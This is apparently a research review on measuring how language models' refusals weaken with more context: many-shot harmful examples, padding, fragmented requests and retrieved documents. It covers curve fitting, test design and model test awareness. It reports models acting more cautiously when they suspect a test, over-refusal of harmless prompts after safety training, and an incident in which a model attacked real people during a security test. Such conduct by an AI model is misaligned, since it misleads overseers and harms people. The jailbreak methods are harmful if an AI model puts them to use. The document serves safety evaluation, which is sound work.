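The paper gives conflicting figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens. It is about 10% in the abstract but half the original rate in the results section, which would be about 40%. Grok 4 Fast also could no longer complete the harmless tasks, so many of the missing refusals may be due to the model no longer following what it was asked to do. The compliance rate alone would suggest a large loss of safety with either figure.

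GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level, probably mostly because the model lost ability, though the fall might look like an improvement in safety. If the model performed as well on the harmful tasks it attempted as on harmless ones, its score would be the share of harmful tasks it attempted multiplied by its score on harmless tasks. That gives about 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with 200,000 tokens, which is roughly the threefold drop that Hadeliya and colleagues report. Lost ability halved the score, while the extra refusals reduced it by just over a third. At 800,000 tokens the model refused less than at 200,000, but its performance had declined further.

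DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to a real loss of refusal. Up to 50,000 tokens, its refusals fell and its score on harmful tasks rose, both by small amounts, and it stayed fairly capable on harmless tasks even at longer lengths. Hadeliya and colleagues stopped GPT-5's harmless tests at 10,000 tokens because of the cost, so there are no harmless-task results to show whether its ability also fell at higher doses.

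The refusal rate also doesn't show when a refusal happens. Some agents ran a search or called another tool before refusing, and they could earn partial credit for harmful steps they had already completed. Longer contexts made these delayed refusals a larger share of the total, especially in Grok 4 Fast. An agent could therefore do more harm before refusing while its refusal rate stayed constant. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals at long context lengths.

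### Failure to understand and failure to refuse

Fu and colleagues designed a test to separate these two failures. When they split the harmful aim into fragments, the average share of safe responses fell from 55% with no added text to 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000.

Fu and colleagues counted every answer that did not fulfil the harmful aim as safe, so a model that couldn't work out the aim would also have been scored as safe. They therefore wrote harmless counterparts and checked whether the model could work out the aim in those. In the most demanding condition, GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, identified the harmless aim 100% of the time at every length, while its share of safe responses to the harmful versions fell from 86% to 40%. The loss of safety was therefore not due to a general failure to understand. The gap is wide, although the published accuracies are all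 multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were few harmless test items.

When the context stated the request in full, GPT-oss-20b gave safe responses to harmful requests 99% of the time at 64,000 tokens. But it handled only 75% of the harmless requests correctly in the same condition, down from 95% with no added text, so it may have missed some of the harmful requests instead of refusing them.

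A model can also understand an aim without recognising that it is harmful. Fu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. When the model had little time to reason, it put the information together without identifying the aim as harmful in 73% of responses. With the most reasoning, it did so in 13%. It gave a warning but still complied in a further 20% of responses with little reasoning and 10% with the most. These figures describe only what the model wrote, so they don't prove that better recognition caused the improvement.

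The amount of reasoning also changes the dose-response curve. In GPT-oss-120b, a larger model, 64,000 tokens of context lowered the share of safe responses from 72% to 12% at the lowest reasoning setting, and from 92% to 63% at the highest. A benchmark dose applies only to the reasoning setting used to measure it.

### The controls

The factorial design in the previous section includes two controls, the bare request and prompts that add only filler. Ordinary prose makes better filler than random tokens because it is closer to what a model would receive in use. GPT-4.1-nano also did better on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction than when it was random tokens, so random text itself seems to be disruptive.

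The results above point to two more controls. One is a set of harmless tasks that match the harmful ones in difficulty and format, repeated at every dose. If the model never refuses these, its score on them estimates f × c. The harmful score divided by the harmless score then estimates 1 − r, the share of understood requests that the model does not refuse. This estimate is unreliable when both scores are close to zero, as they were for Grok 4 Fast. Harmless tasks also reveal excessive refusal. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with two versions that had extra safety training. Both versions were much safer, but they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

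The other is a check that the model still finds the request. A tester can give the model the same context and ask it to restate the final request without answering it. This should be a separate trial, because restating a request might change whether the model refuses it. The tester should also compare the number of tokens sent with the number the model received. In a self-published pilot study by Failure First, a research group concerned with AI in robots, prompts of 8,000 and 15,000 tokens were sent to a model with a 4,096-token context window. The software cut off the beginning of each prompt, including the safety instructions, without warning. The results at the two highest doses therefore reflected the model's behaviour without those instructions.

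### Models that recognise a test

Models often behave more cautiously when they recognise a test. Garg and colleagues gave four open models 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones in English and five Indian languages, and placed different notes before the requests. A note calling the conversation a formal safety evaluation raised refusal of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, and of harmless ones by 3.9. Even a note saying that a safety team would review the logs raised refusal of harmful requests by 4.6 points, compared with a note that mentioned only routine logging.

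A dose-response study can mislead if the model's recognition of a test depends on the dose. A harmful request on its own looks like a test question, but the same request after a long, realistic conversation may look like ordinary use. If recognition disappeared as the context grew, compliance might rise by 13.8 points, more than the usual benchmark response of 10% extra risk, and the tester would attribute the whole rise to accumulated context. Unnatural padding could have the opposite effect by making a long prompt look more like a test than a short one.

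Garg and colleagues tested models with 24 to 72 billion weights and no reasoning, but the newest models also commonly recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

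How much this changes behaviour is less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of its automated audits of the same model, but gave little indication of how the model would otherwise have behaved. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that found only a limited effect from awareness that models state openly. By contrast, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed a model's compliance with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being in a test.

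Discarding the answers in which a model mentions a test would introduce a new bias. In an experiment reported in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), researchers either kept or deleted such a remark, then let the model continue reasoning. The model refused more often when its reasoning returned to the idea of a test, whether or not they had kept the original remark. The remaining answers would therefore come disproportionately from reasoning that was less likely to end in refusal. Discarding answers this way would also miss cases in which a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

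A better approach is to run every dose both with and without a note that the conversation is a test. If the note changes the log-odds of compliance by the same amount at every dose, test awareness probably doesn't explain the curve's shape. If the effect varies, the tester has to find out why, because the note may add nothing at some doses either when the model already treats the conversation as a likely test or when it misses the note in a long context.

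Compliance still counts when the model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model attacked real people during a security test, often reasoning that they were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

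### Doses, requests and repeated draws

The pilot by Failure First was too small to establish how compliance changes with dose. It tested five prompts at each of five doses, and the model complied with 4, 2, 2, 2 and 4 of them as the dose rose from zero to 15,000 tokens. This U-shape could easily be due to chance. A result of 2 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 77%, and 4 out of 5 with 38% to 96%. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.52 for the difference between the two. The judge also had a false positive rate of 31%, and Failure First acknowledges that the pattern may be noise.

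With separate requests at each dose, a tester would need about 23 requests per dose for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true compliance rates of 40% and 80%. Detecting a benchmark response of 10% extra risk above a 1% background would take about 90 requests per dose. Estimating the benchmark dose precisely would take more, because the tester also has to find where the curve crosses that level.

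Doses should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before. Doubling from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 gives eight doses, plus zero. Eight doses spaced a fixed number of tokens apart would start at 16,384 and miss the early weak point that Kim and colleagues found at around 1,000. Doubling still leaves wide gaps at the top of the range, and Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. A tester can run a small pilot first, then add doses where the response changes fastest.

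Using the same requests at every dose makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose a model complies with 10 of 200 requests at dose zero and 20 of 200 at a higher dose. A chi-squared test for independent groups gives a p-value of about 0.06. But if the model switched from refusal to compliance on 11 requests and back on only one, McNemar's test, which counts only the requests where the response changed, gives 0.006. Garg and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare their notes.

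A tester also needs several randomly drawn contexts, or may mistake the effect of one unusual text for that of length. Reordering the same examples is not enough, since order made little difference in Kim and colleagues' tests. A good compromise is to draw several long texts and cut each one to every dose, so that each shorter version contains only material that is also in the longer ones.

Repeated answers to the same request carry less information than answers to new requests. If each request has m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, n answers in total are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating the average compliance rate at one dose. With 20 answers to each of 100 requests and a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 answers are equivalent to only about 300 independent ones.

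A mixed-effects model is a regression that accounts for this by giving each request and each context its own adjustment:

logit P = α + β log(d + 1) + u + v

Here d is the dose, and u and v are the adjustments for the request and the context. The model assumes that each set of adjustments follows a bell curve around zero, and estimates its spread. The effect of context may also differ between requests, so it often makes sense to let β vary between them too.

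Setting u and v to zero in such a model gives the compliance rate for a typical request in a typical context, but the average over all requests can be much higher. If the typical rate is 1% and u has a standard deviation of 2, the average is about 4%, because the language model answers a few requests far more readily than the rest. The benchmark response concerns the share of all test requests that the language model answers, so the tester should average the predicted rates over requests and contexts before calculating the benchmark dose. Garg and colleagues used a related method, generalised estimating equations, which estimates average effects directly.

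## Fitting a curve to harmful examples

Once a tester has compliance rates at several doses, the next step is to find an equation that describes how they rise. Most published attempts use harmful examples, and the usual starting point is Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 2.0. The company's summary, no effect with 5 examples and a consistent effect with 256, is tidier than the detailed figures. These are the shares of requests that drew a harmful answer, for four kinds of request:

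| Harmful examples | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

All the published rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 requests of each kind, giving a margin of error of about six percentage points for rates near 50%. The number of examples needed to elicit harmful answers also depends heavily on the task. When the examples showed an assistant insulting people who asked harmless questions, Claude 2.0 gave insulting answers more than half the time after only about eight examples.

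### The power law

Anthropic did not fit its curve to these rates. It took harmful answers written in advance and calculated the probability that the model would produce each one, word for word, after n harmful examples. The average negative log-probability followed this equation:

−E[log P] = C n^(−α) + K

E stands for the average over many requests and answers. A lower value means that the harmful answers have become more likely.

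C sets the height of the curve. With one example, the value is C + K. The exponent α sets how quickly the model learns from the examples, since each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). K is the level that the curve approaches as n grows. If K is zero, the curve is a pure power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

Suppose the harmful answer is the single word "yes", with C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0.1. The negative log-probability is 4.1 after one example, 1.1 after 16 and 0.35 after 256. If these values were the same for every question, the probabilities would be about 2%, 33% and 70%. The probability would never exceed e^(−0.1), or about 90%, however many examples came first.

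Anthropic found the same pattern in five models from four developers, including its own Claude 2.0, when it used yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits. It also found the pattern in six sets of ordinary questions unrelated to safety. Anthropic concluded that harmful examples probably work through the same mechanism as in-context learning in general. Changing the format of the examples altered C a good deal but hardly changed α. Safety training also mostly changed C, while larger models tended to have a higher α.

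### Why the power law doesn't give a compliance rate

The power law describes the probability of one particular wording of a harmful answer, but a harmful request can have a vast number of such answers. For requests about illegal or regulated goods, Anthropic's graph shows negative log-probabilities of around 500 with up to 32 examples, or a probability of about 1 in 10^217. Yet after 32 examples, 11.7% of the model's actual answers to such requests were harmful.

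Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but averaging creates another. Suppose the probability of the harmful answer is 90% for one question and one in a million for another. The average probability is 45%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.09%, because the least likely answers dominate the average of logarithms. The converted figure can never be higher than the true average, so at best the power law gives a lower limit on the compliance rate.

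The equation also fails at dose zero. As n approaches zero, C n^(−α) grows without limit, which implies that a model given no examples would never comply. This is a serious drawback because a tester needs the background response to calculate extra risk. A bounded version, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, gives C + K at dose zero. The constant n_c is the number of examples at which the curve begins to bend.

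A tester who wants to know how many requests the model will answer therefore has to fit a curve to the answers themselves.

### From Bayes' rule to an S-shaped curve

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) derives such a curve by treating the model as if it had two modes of behaviour, safe and harmful. If the harmful mode has probability λ before any examples, its odds are λ/(1 − λ).

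Each example is evidence about which mode the situation calls for. By Bayes' rule, a harmful example multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability in the harmful mode to its probability in the safe mode. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

L = log(λ / (1 − λ)) + w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n

L is the log-odds of the harmful mode after n examples, and w_i is the logarithm of the ratio for example i, given the examples before it. The probability of the harmful mode is then 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

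Suppose the harmful mode starts with a probability of 1%, and each example is twice as likely in the harmful mode as in the safe one. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double with every example:

| Examples | Odds of the harmful mode | Probability of the harmful mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |
| 13 | 8,192 to 99 | 99% |

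Each example adds the same amount to the log-odds (log 2, or 0.69), but its effect on the probability varies. The first three examples raise the probability by about six percentage points, while going from five examples to seven raises it by 32 points. After ten, it has little room left to rise. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, even though the evidence accumulates steadily.

A model in the harmful mode may still refuse some requests, and a model in the safe mode may answer a few. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a floor and a ceiling:

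P = p_s + (p_h − p_s) / (1 + e^(−L))

Here p_s is the chance of a harmful answer in the safe mode, and p_h is the chance in the harmful mode.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether two modes are enough by recording the internal activations of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, under different contexts and grouping them into clusters. Two clusters described the data better than one, three or four, after a penalty for complexity. This is only weak support for the theory, because differences in what the model had read could split the activations into two groups, whether or not those groups correspond to safe and harmful behaviour.

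### How much each example adds

If all examples carried equal evidence, the log-odds would rise in a straight line with n. Zhang and colleagues make this simplification, but their results don't fit it well. They tested seven models that accept both images and text, with 0, 4, 8 and 12 harmful examples. In the text-only condition, GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers to 10.8%, 29.2%, 35.7% and 46.9% of requests. Averaged over the seven models, the first four examples added 0.93 to the log-odds, the next four 0.34 and the last four 0.39. In every model, the first four added the most. A ceiling well below 100% on the rate of harmful answers could produce the same pattern, but the equation they fitted has no such ceiling.

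The slowdown is clearer in Anthropic's data, which cover a wider range. For requests about deception, each extra example between 8 and 16 added about 0.2 to the log-odds, but each extra example between 64 and 205 added about 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues suggest one reason is that similar examples repeat much of the same evidence. They subtract a penalty from the log-odds for each pair of harmful examples, with a larger penalty when the two cover similar topics. This formula can't hold for large numbers of examples, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples. If each example added 0.5 and each pair subtracted 0.01, the log-odds would peak at about 50 examples and then fall.

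*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* takes the slowdown from Anthropic's power law. If the evidence from the nth example is A n^(−α), then adding up the contributions of N examples gives approximately:

A N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

Writing γ for A/(1 − α) and b for the log-odds at dose zero, the full equation is:

L = b + γ N^(1−α)

The equations researchers have used are closely related. With α = 0, every example counts equally and the log-odds rise in proportion to N, as Zhang and colleagues assume. With α between 0 and 1, later examples count for less. As α approaches 1, the contributions shrink as 1/n, and their sum grows like log N. Dai and Patel fitted a curve that uses log(N + 1), adding the 1 to keep the logarithm finite at N = 0.

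Anthropic's rates for deception make it possible to compare these versions. The forecasts below come from straight lines fitted by least squares to the log-odds at 16, 32 and 64 examples, then extended to the higher doses:

| Log-odds rise in proportion to | Forecast at 128 examples | Forecast at 205 examples |
|---|---|---|
| n | 92% | 99.7% |
| √n (α = 0.5) | 80% | 95% |
| log(n + 1) | 66% | 81% |
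| Measured rate | 51% | 73% |

The logarithm gives the best forecast, but it is still 15 percentage points too high at 128 examples. It is also too high for discrimination and for regulated goods. Three data points are too few for a precise forecast, and the rate at 16 examples is based on about 15 harmful answers. Still, the comparison shows that curves passing close to the same data can give very different forecasts.

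The choice between n, √n and log(n + 1) matters at low doses too. Take three curves that all start at log-odds of −4 (a probability of 1.8%) and reach 50% at 25 examples. At five examples, the curve using n gives 4%, the one using √n gives 10%, and the one using log(n + 1) gives 14%. A benchmark dose usually lies in this lower part of the curve, so a tester who measured only the 50% point could get an estimate of it that is far off.

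### Predicting the crossover point

The equation in *Belief Dynamics* can be solved for the number of examples at which the behaviour in the examples becomes as likely as the model's default. At that point the log-odds are zero, so:

N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

With b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the ratio −b/γ is 5 and the exponent is 2, so the crossover comes at 25 examples. The crossover is sensitive to α, falling to about 15 examples at α = 0.4 and rising to about 56 at α = 0.6.

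The researchers tested the formula on yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" Each of the five main sets had 1,000 statements associated with one attitude, such as psychopathy, narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. For half of the statements, the answer that matched the attitude was "no", so a model couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything. The researchers gave the model up to 128 examples, all with the matching answer. They used 100 random sequences of examples for each condition and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model.

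They also steered the models, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations to push it towards or away from the attitude. In their theory, steering changes the starting log-odds and examples supply evidence, so the two effects should add up:

L = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength and a is its effect per unit. Setting m to zero gives the equation for an unsteered model.

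The predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and at 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The fit to the full set of probabilities was similarly close, including in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which began expressing the attitudes after only a few examples. The fit was somewhat weaker (0.87) for positive attitudes that the models were already likely to express.

These results are strong, but they don't show whether results from short contexts can predict behaviour in longer ones, which a safety tester would want to know. The researchers fitted the equation at some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at others, but the fitted data already included every number of examples. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate values, because predictions that were always twice the true number would have a correlation of 1.

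The steering worked only within limits, and when the researchers steered too strongly, the models' answers drifted towards chance, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini.

The questions also test something very different from refusal. A one-word "yes" to an unpleasant statement gives the user nothing dangerous. The same equation may describe how often models answer requests for harmful instructions, but these experiments didn't measure that.

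### Comparing four curves on the same data

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared four equations directly. Two were Anthropic's power law and its bounded version. Another was what they call a logistic law:

C / (1 + (n/n_c)^(−α)) + K

This is the Hill curve that toxicologists use, in a different notation. K is the floor, K + C is the ceiling, n_c is the dose that produces half of the total rise, and α is the steepness. If K = 0 and C = 1, the log-odds equal α log(n/n_c), so the curve is a straight line when log-odds are plotted against log dose. Dai and Patel's curve is nearly the same, with n + 1 in place of n.

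The remaining equation is the Bayesian law that Arora and colleagues derived themselves. In its simplest form, it can be rearranged as:

P = P₋ + (P₊ − P₋) / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + k n log(P₊/P₋)

P₊ is the probability of the correct answer if the model has identified the task, and P₋ is the probability if it hasn't. ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the starting weights of these two possibilities, and k measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The structure is the same as in Zhang and colleagues' account, with a floor, a ceiling and log-odds that rise in proportion to n.

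For the main comparison, Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sequences of symbols generated by five random processes. Each test prompt contained several short sequences from one process, and the model had to predict the last symbol of the next sequence. Only models with at least three layers learned from the examples in the prompt, so the averages leave out the smaller models.

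Arora and colleagues first fitted each curve to all of the points, then to only the first 5% and used it to predict the rest. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the average observed probability:

| Curve | Error when fitted to all points | Error when predicting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Hill curve | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
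| Bayesian law | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

The four curves fit the full data almost equally well. The Hill curve has the smallest error and the Bayesian law the largest, but the difference is only about 4%. The order changes when the curves are used to predict from the first 5% of points, where the bounded power law's error is more than twice the Bayesian law's. How closely a curve fits the tested range is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it will forecast beyond that range.

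The artificial data also suit the Bayesian law unusually well because each example was drawn independently from one of five fixed processes, which is close to what the law assumes. But examples in ordinary language overlap in content, and the log-odds in Anthropic's data rose much more slowly than in proportion to n.

The curves fit less closely on data from seven real Llama and Gemma models. These models had 1 billion to 405 billion weights and were tested on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. When each curve was fitted to all the points, the average error ranged from 0.160 for the Hill curve to 0.168 for the power law, around six times as large as on the artificial data. Most of the differences between curves were not statistically significant. Errors varied far more between models than between curves, from about 0.07 in Llama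 3.1 8B to 0.29 in Gemma 2B.

Arora and colleagues also discarded the last 10% of each context window, because many models deteriorated there. This makes sense for studying how models learn from examples, but a curve fitted without that region could miss large rises in compliance. Kim and colleagues found some of the largest rises near the limit of the window.

The comparison also limits what testers can infer from a good fit about how models work. Arora and colleagues note that equations with no basis in Bayes' rule fitted equally well, so they don't claim to have proved that language models reason in a Bayesian way. The derivation gives testers a reason to try an S-shaped curve, but they still have to check whether it suits their data.

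### Predictions for untested conditions

Zhang and colleagues offer the most direct test on harmful requests. They fitted an S-shaped curve to part of their data and used it to predict the rest:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = a + b k_h + c r + d ε + e m

In this equation, k_h is the number of harmful examples, r is their share of all the examples, ε is the strength of the adversarial changes to the prompt, and m is the number of harmful topics that the examples cover. The constants a to e come from the fit.

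On the conditions left out of the fit, the predicted rates differed from the measured ones by 3.1 percentage points on average. The root-mean-square error was 3.5 points, with similar values for image, text and mixed prompts. Repeated runs of the same condition typically varied by one to three points, which left little room for a better result. But the error is still large compared with a benchmark response. GPT-5.4's rate without examples was 10.8%, so an extra risk of 10% means a rise of 8.9 points, and the average error is about a third of that.

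Zhang and colleagues don't describe how they chose which conditions to leave out of the fit. If these lay between conditions used in the fit, predicting them was relatively easy. The tests also used at most 12 examples, which is a small number. Zhang and colleagues altered the final requests to make them harder to refuse, so even the rates at dose zero, 11% to 37% for text, reflect an attack. The curve may look different for plainly worded requests.

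Another result supports the idea that accumulated evidence is what matters. When Zhang and colleagues spread the same examples over several turns of a conversation, the rate for Qwen3-VL-8B rose in much the same way. With eight text examples, it reached 47%, compared with 53% when they all came in one message.

A study of image generators provides a precedent for using the Hill curve where the dose is something other than context. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, from 0% to 9.6%. That share was the dose, and the response was the share of unsafe images among 10,000 that the model generated. Nine in ten of the prompts were adversarial, and the effect appeared only with those.

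The fitted curve was:

q = 16.6% + 10.6% × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

Here p is the unsafe share of the training data, in percent. Even with no unsafe pictures in training, 16.6% of the generated images were unsafe. Half of the possible rise above that level had occurred by p = 1.2%, the share that occurred naturally in the researchers' data. The Hill curve explained 94% of the variation between conditions, against 70% for a straight line and 88% for a curve based on the square root of p.

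Friedrich and colleagues then checked the curve by training a model with 9.6% unsafe data. They report that the curve predicted 26.3% unsafe images and that they measured 26.4%, although their main table gives 26.2% for the same model. The agreement is close either way, but the test was easy. They had already measured 26.4% for another model trained at 9.6% on a larger collection, and that result would have predicted the new one just as well. The seven conditions also covered only four different doses, and a Hill curve has four adjustable parameters, so it was almost certain to fit them closely.

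The researchers later added a model trained with 0.6% unsafe data, which provides a better test because no earlier condition had used that dose. The fitted curve implies a rise of 3.3 percentage points above the model with no unsafe data. The measured rise was 2.7 points, on a smaller set of 4,000 prompts with a standard error of about 0.6 points for each rate. The curve therefore did well between tested doses, in a setting where researchers could control the dose exactly. This isn't direct evidence about how refusals weaken as context accumulates, because training changes a model's weights, which context doesn't do.

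### Where the claim of a predictable curve holds

The evidence for an S-shaped curve is strongest for yes-or-no questions about attitudes. In several models, with up to 128 examples, the curve fits the probabilities closely and predicts the effect of steering strengths that were not in the fit. These tasks are convenient because the answer is one word whose probability researchers can read directly, and because the models go from rarely giving it to nearly always giving it.

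For harmful requests, compliance rises with the number of examples in some models, within the range of doses tested. Claude 2.0's compliance rose fairly steadily in all four categories, and the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested became more compliant with each increase in the number of examples. But in Dai and Patel's tests, the compliance rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B stayed low even after 128 harmful examples, so those data are not enough to estimate its half-effect dose. In Kim and colleagues' work, compliance sometimes fell before rising again, which none of the S-shaped curves here can describe.

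Extending a curve to untested doses has much less support. Anthropic presents its power law as a way to forecast how much context an attack would need, but that forecast concerns the probability of particular answers. The best simple forecast from its deception data was still 8 to 15 percentage points too high. On artificial data, four equations fitted the full data equally well, but the choice between them more than doubled the forecasting error.

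Testers should measure refusals at the largest dose users could reach and fit more than one curve. If the curves agree at the dose of interest, the choice of equation matters little. If they disagree, taking more measurements near that dose will help more than finding a better argument for one of the equations.

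## Benign retrieved documents

Harmful examples may weaken refusal because they show the model an assistant that complies. Retrieved documents are usually encyclopedia articles, web pages or company files in which nobody answers a harmful request, but they can weaken refusal too. When An and colleagues added five Wikipedia paragraphs, Llama-3-8B became about 30 times as likely to give an unsafe answer.

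### How retrieval sets the dose

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever searches a collection for the k documents that best match the user's request. A template joins an instruction, these documents and the request into one prompt, which the model answers. An and colleagues split English Wikipedia into about 20 million paragraphs and searched them with BM25, a standard retriever that scores a paragraph by the words it shares with the request, giving rare words more weight.

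Describing the dose takes at least two numbers, one for how many documents there are (k) and one for how relevant they are to the request. The retriever returns its best match first, so the tenth document is usually less relevant than the first, and raising k from one to ten both adds text and lowers its average relevance. If compliance stopped rising after three documents, a tester who recorded only k couldn't tell whether further documents have no effect or whether the later ones were off topic.

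### Safe documents and unsafe answers

An and colleagues checked whether unsafe documents could explain the results. They counted a set of five documents as unsafe if two AI judges, Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B, both flagged the same document in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe by this measure, and most of those were retrieved for questions about malware. Llama Guard 2 also judged the models' answers. The last column below is calculated from the first two columns of figures.

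| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, unsafe documents | Extra risk from safe documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 7.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 5.2% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 8.5% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 12.3% |
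| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | −1.2% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | −2.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 8.1% |

Safe documents raised the rate of unsafe answers in nine of the eleven models. With five documents, though, only the two Mistral models exceeded the usual benchmark response of 10% extra risk.

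When Llama-3-8B answered with retrieval, 81.8% of its unsafe answers came with safe documents, but 94.7% of all document sets were safe. An unsafe set was about four times as likely as a safe one to lead to an unsafe answer. Some of this gap may be due to the questions, which differed between safe and unsafe sets. Malware, for example, was already among Llama-3-8B's weakest subjects without documents.

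The judges may also have missed some unsafe documents, particularly as both had to agree that a document was unsafe. But such errors would have to be very common to explain the result. If truly safe documents had no effect on Llama-3-8B, and the missed ones were as harmful as those the judges caught, about a quarter of the "safe" sets would have to be unsafe to produce the 7.9% rate.

Gemma-7B looks safe because it uses retrieved documents poorly. It correctly answered only 42.5% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents and refused 22.2%, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. It often wrongly treated the documents as irrelevant.

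### How the effect changes with the number of documents

An and colleagues also varied the number of documents. A single document could change a model's behaviour significantly, and more documents tended to produce more unsafe answers. This is a dose-response pattern, but the data are too limited to fit a useful curve. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers had risen only from 0.3% to 9.2% by five documents, so the ceiling and the half-effect dose remain almost entirely unknown.

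A tester who had only those two rates would have to assume a curve to estimate the rate at ten documents. If the log-odds rose in proportion to the number of documents, k, the rate would be 77%. If they rose in proportion to log(k + 1), it would be 25%. If the first document had caused the entire increase, which is a serious possibility, the rate would still be about 9%.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the decline in refusals plateaus early. The paper compares Wikipedia agents built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. One agent ran a single search and read one document, while another searched up to four times and retrieved ten documents each time. Refusals fell notably with the first agent and only slightly further with the second.

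The drop may not be due to the document, because the plain model received neither documents nor the agent's instructions, and the first step added both. Adding more documents may have had little effect because the second agent's searches were less accurate. On a separate set of claims to fact-check, its top five results included 16.8% of the documents needed, compared with 26.7% for the single search. However, Yu and colleagues built a third agent that raised this figure to 49.7% with the same number of documents, and its safety was, if anything, slightly better.

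Other studies vary the number of documents but measure something other than compliance with harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave models three, five or seven documents and counted refusals of harmless questions. A small Llama model was largely unaffected when all the documents were harmless. When some were harmful, it refused far more often, and going from three documents to seven added roughly 20–25% more refusals. This effect might carry over to harmful requests. If so, compliance could fall at high doses when a retriever returns more harmful pages as k grows. *SafeSearch* (2025), a test of search agents, links the number of search results to how easily unreliable ones mislead an agent.

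### Four conditions, five models

RAG-Safety-Bench, built by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, varies the kind of document rather than the number of documents. It gives the model chosen Wikipedia articles without using a retriever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote harmful questions from articles that contained the answers, and the experiments used 346 of these questions, covering 20 kinds of harm.

The table gives the share of responses that conveyed the specific harmful information found in a reference answer. Safety judges called a smaller share of responses harmful.

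| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles without it | Random safe articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
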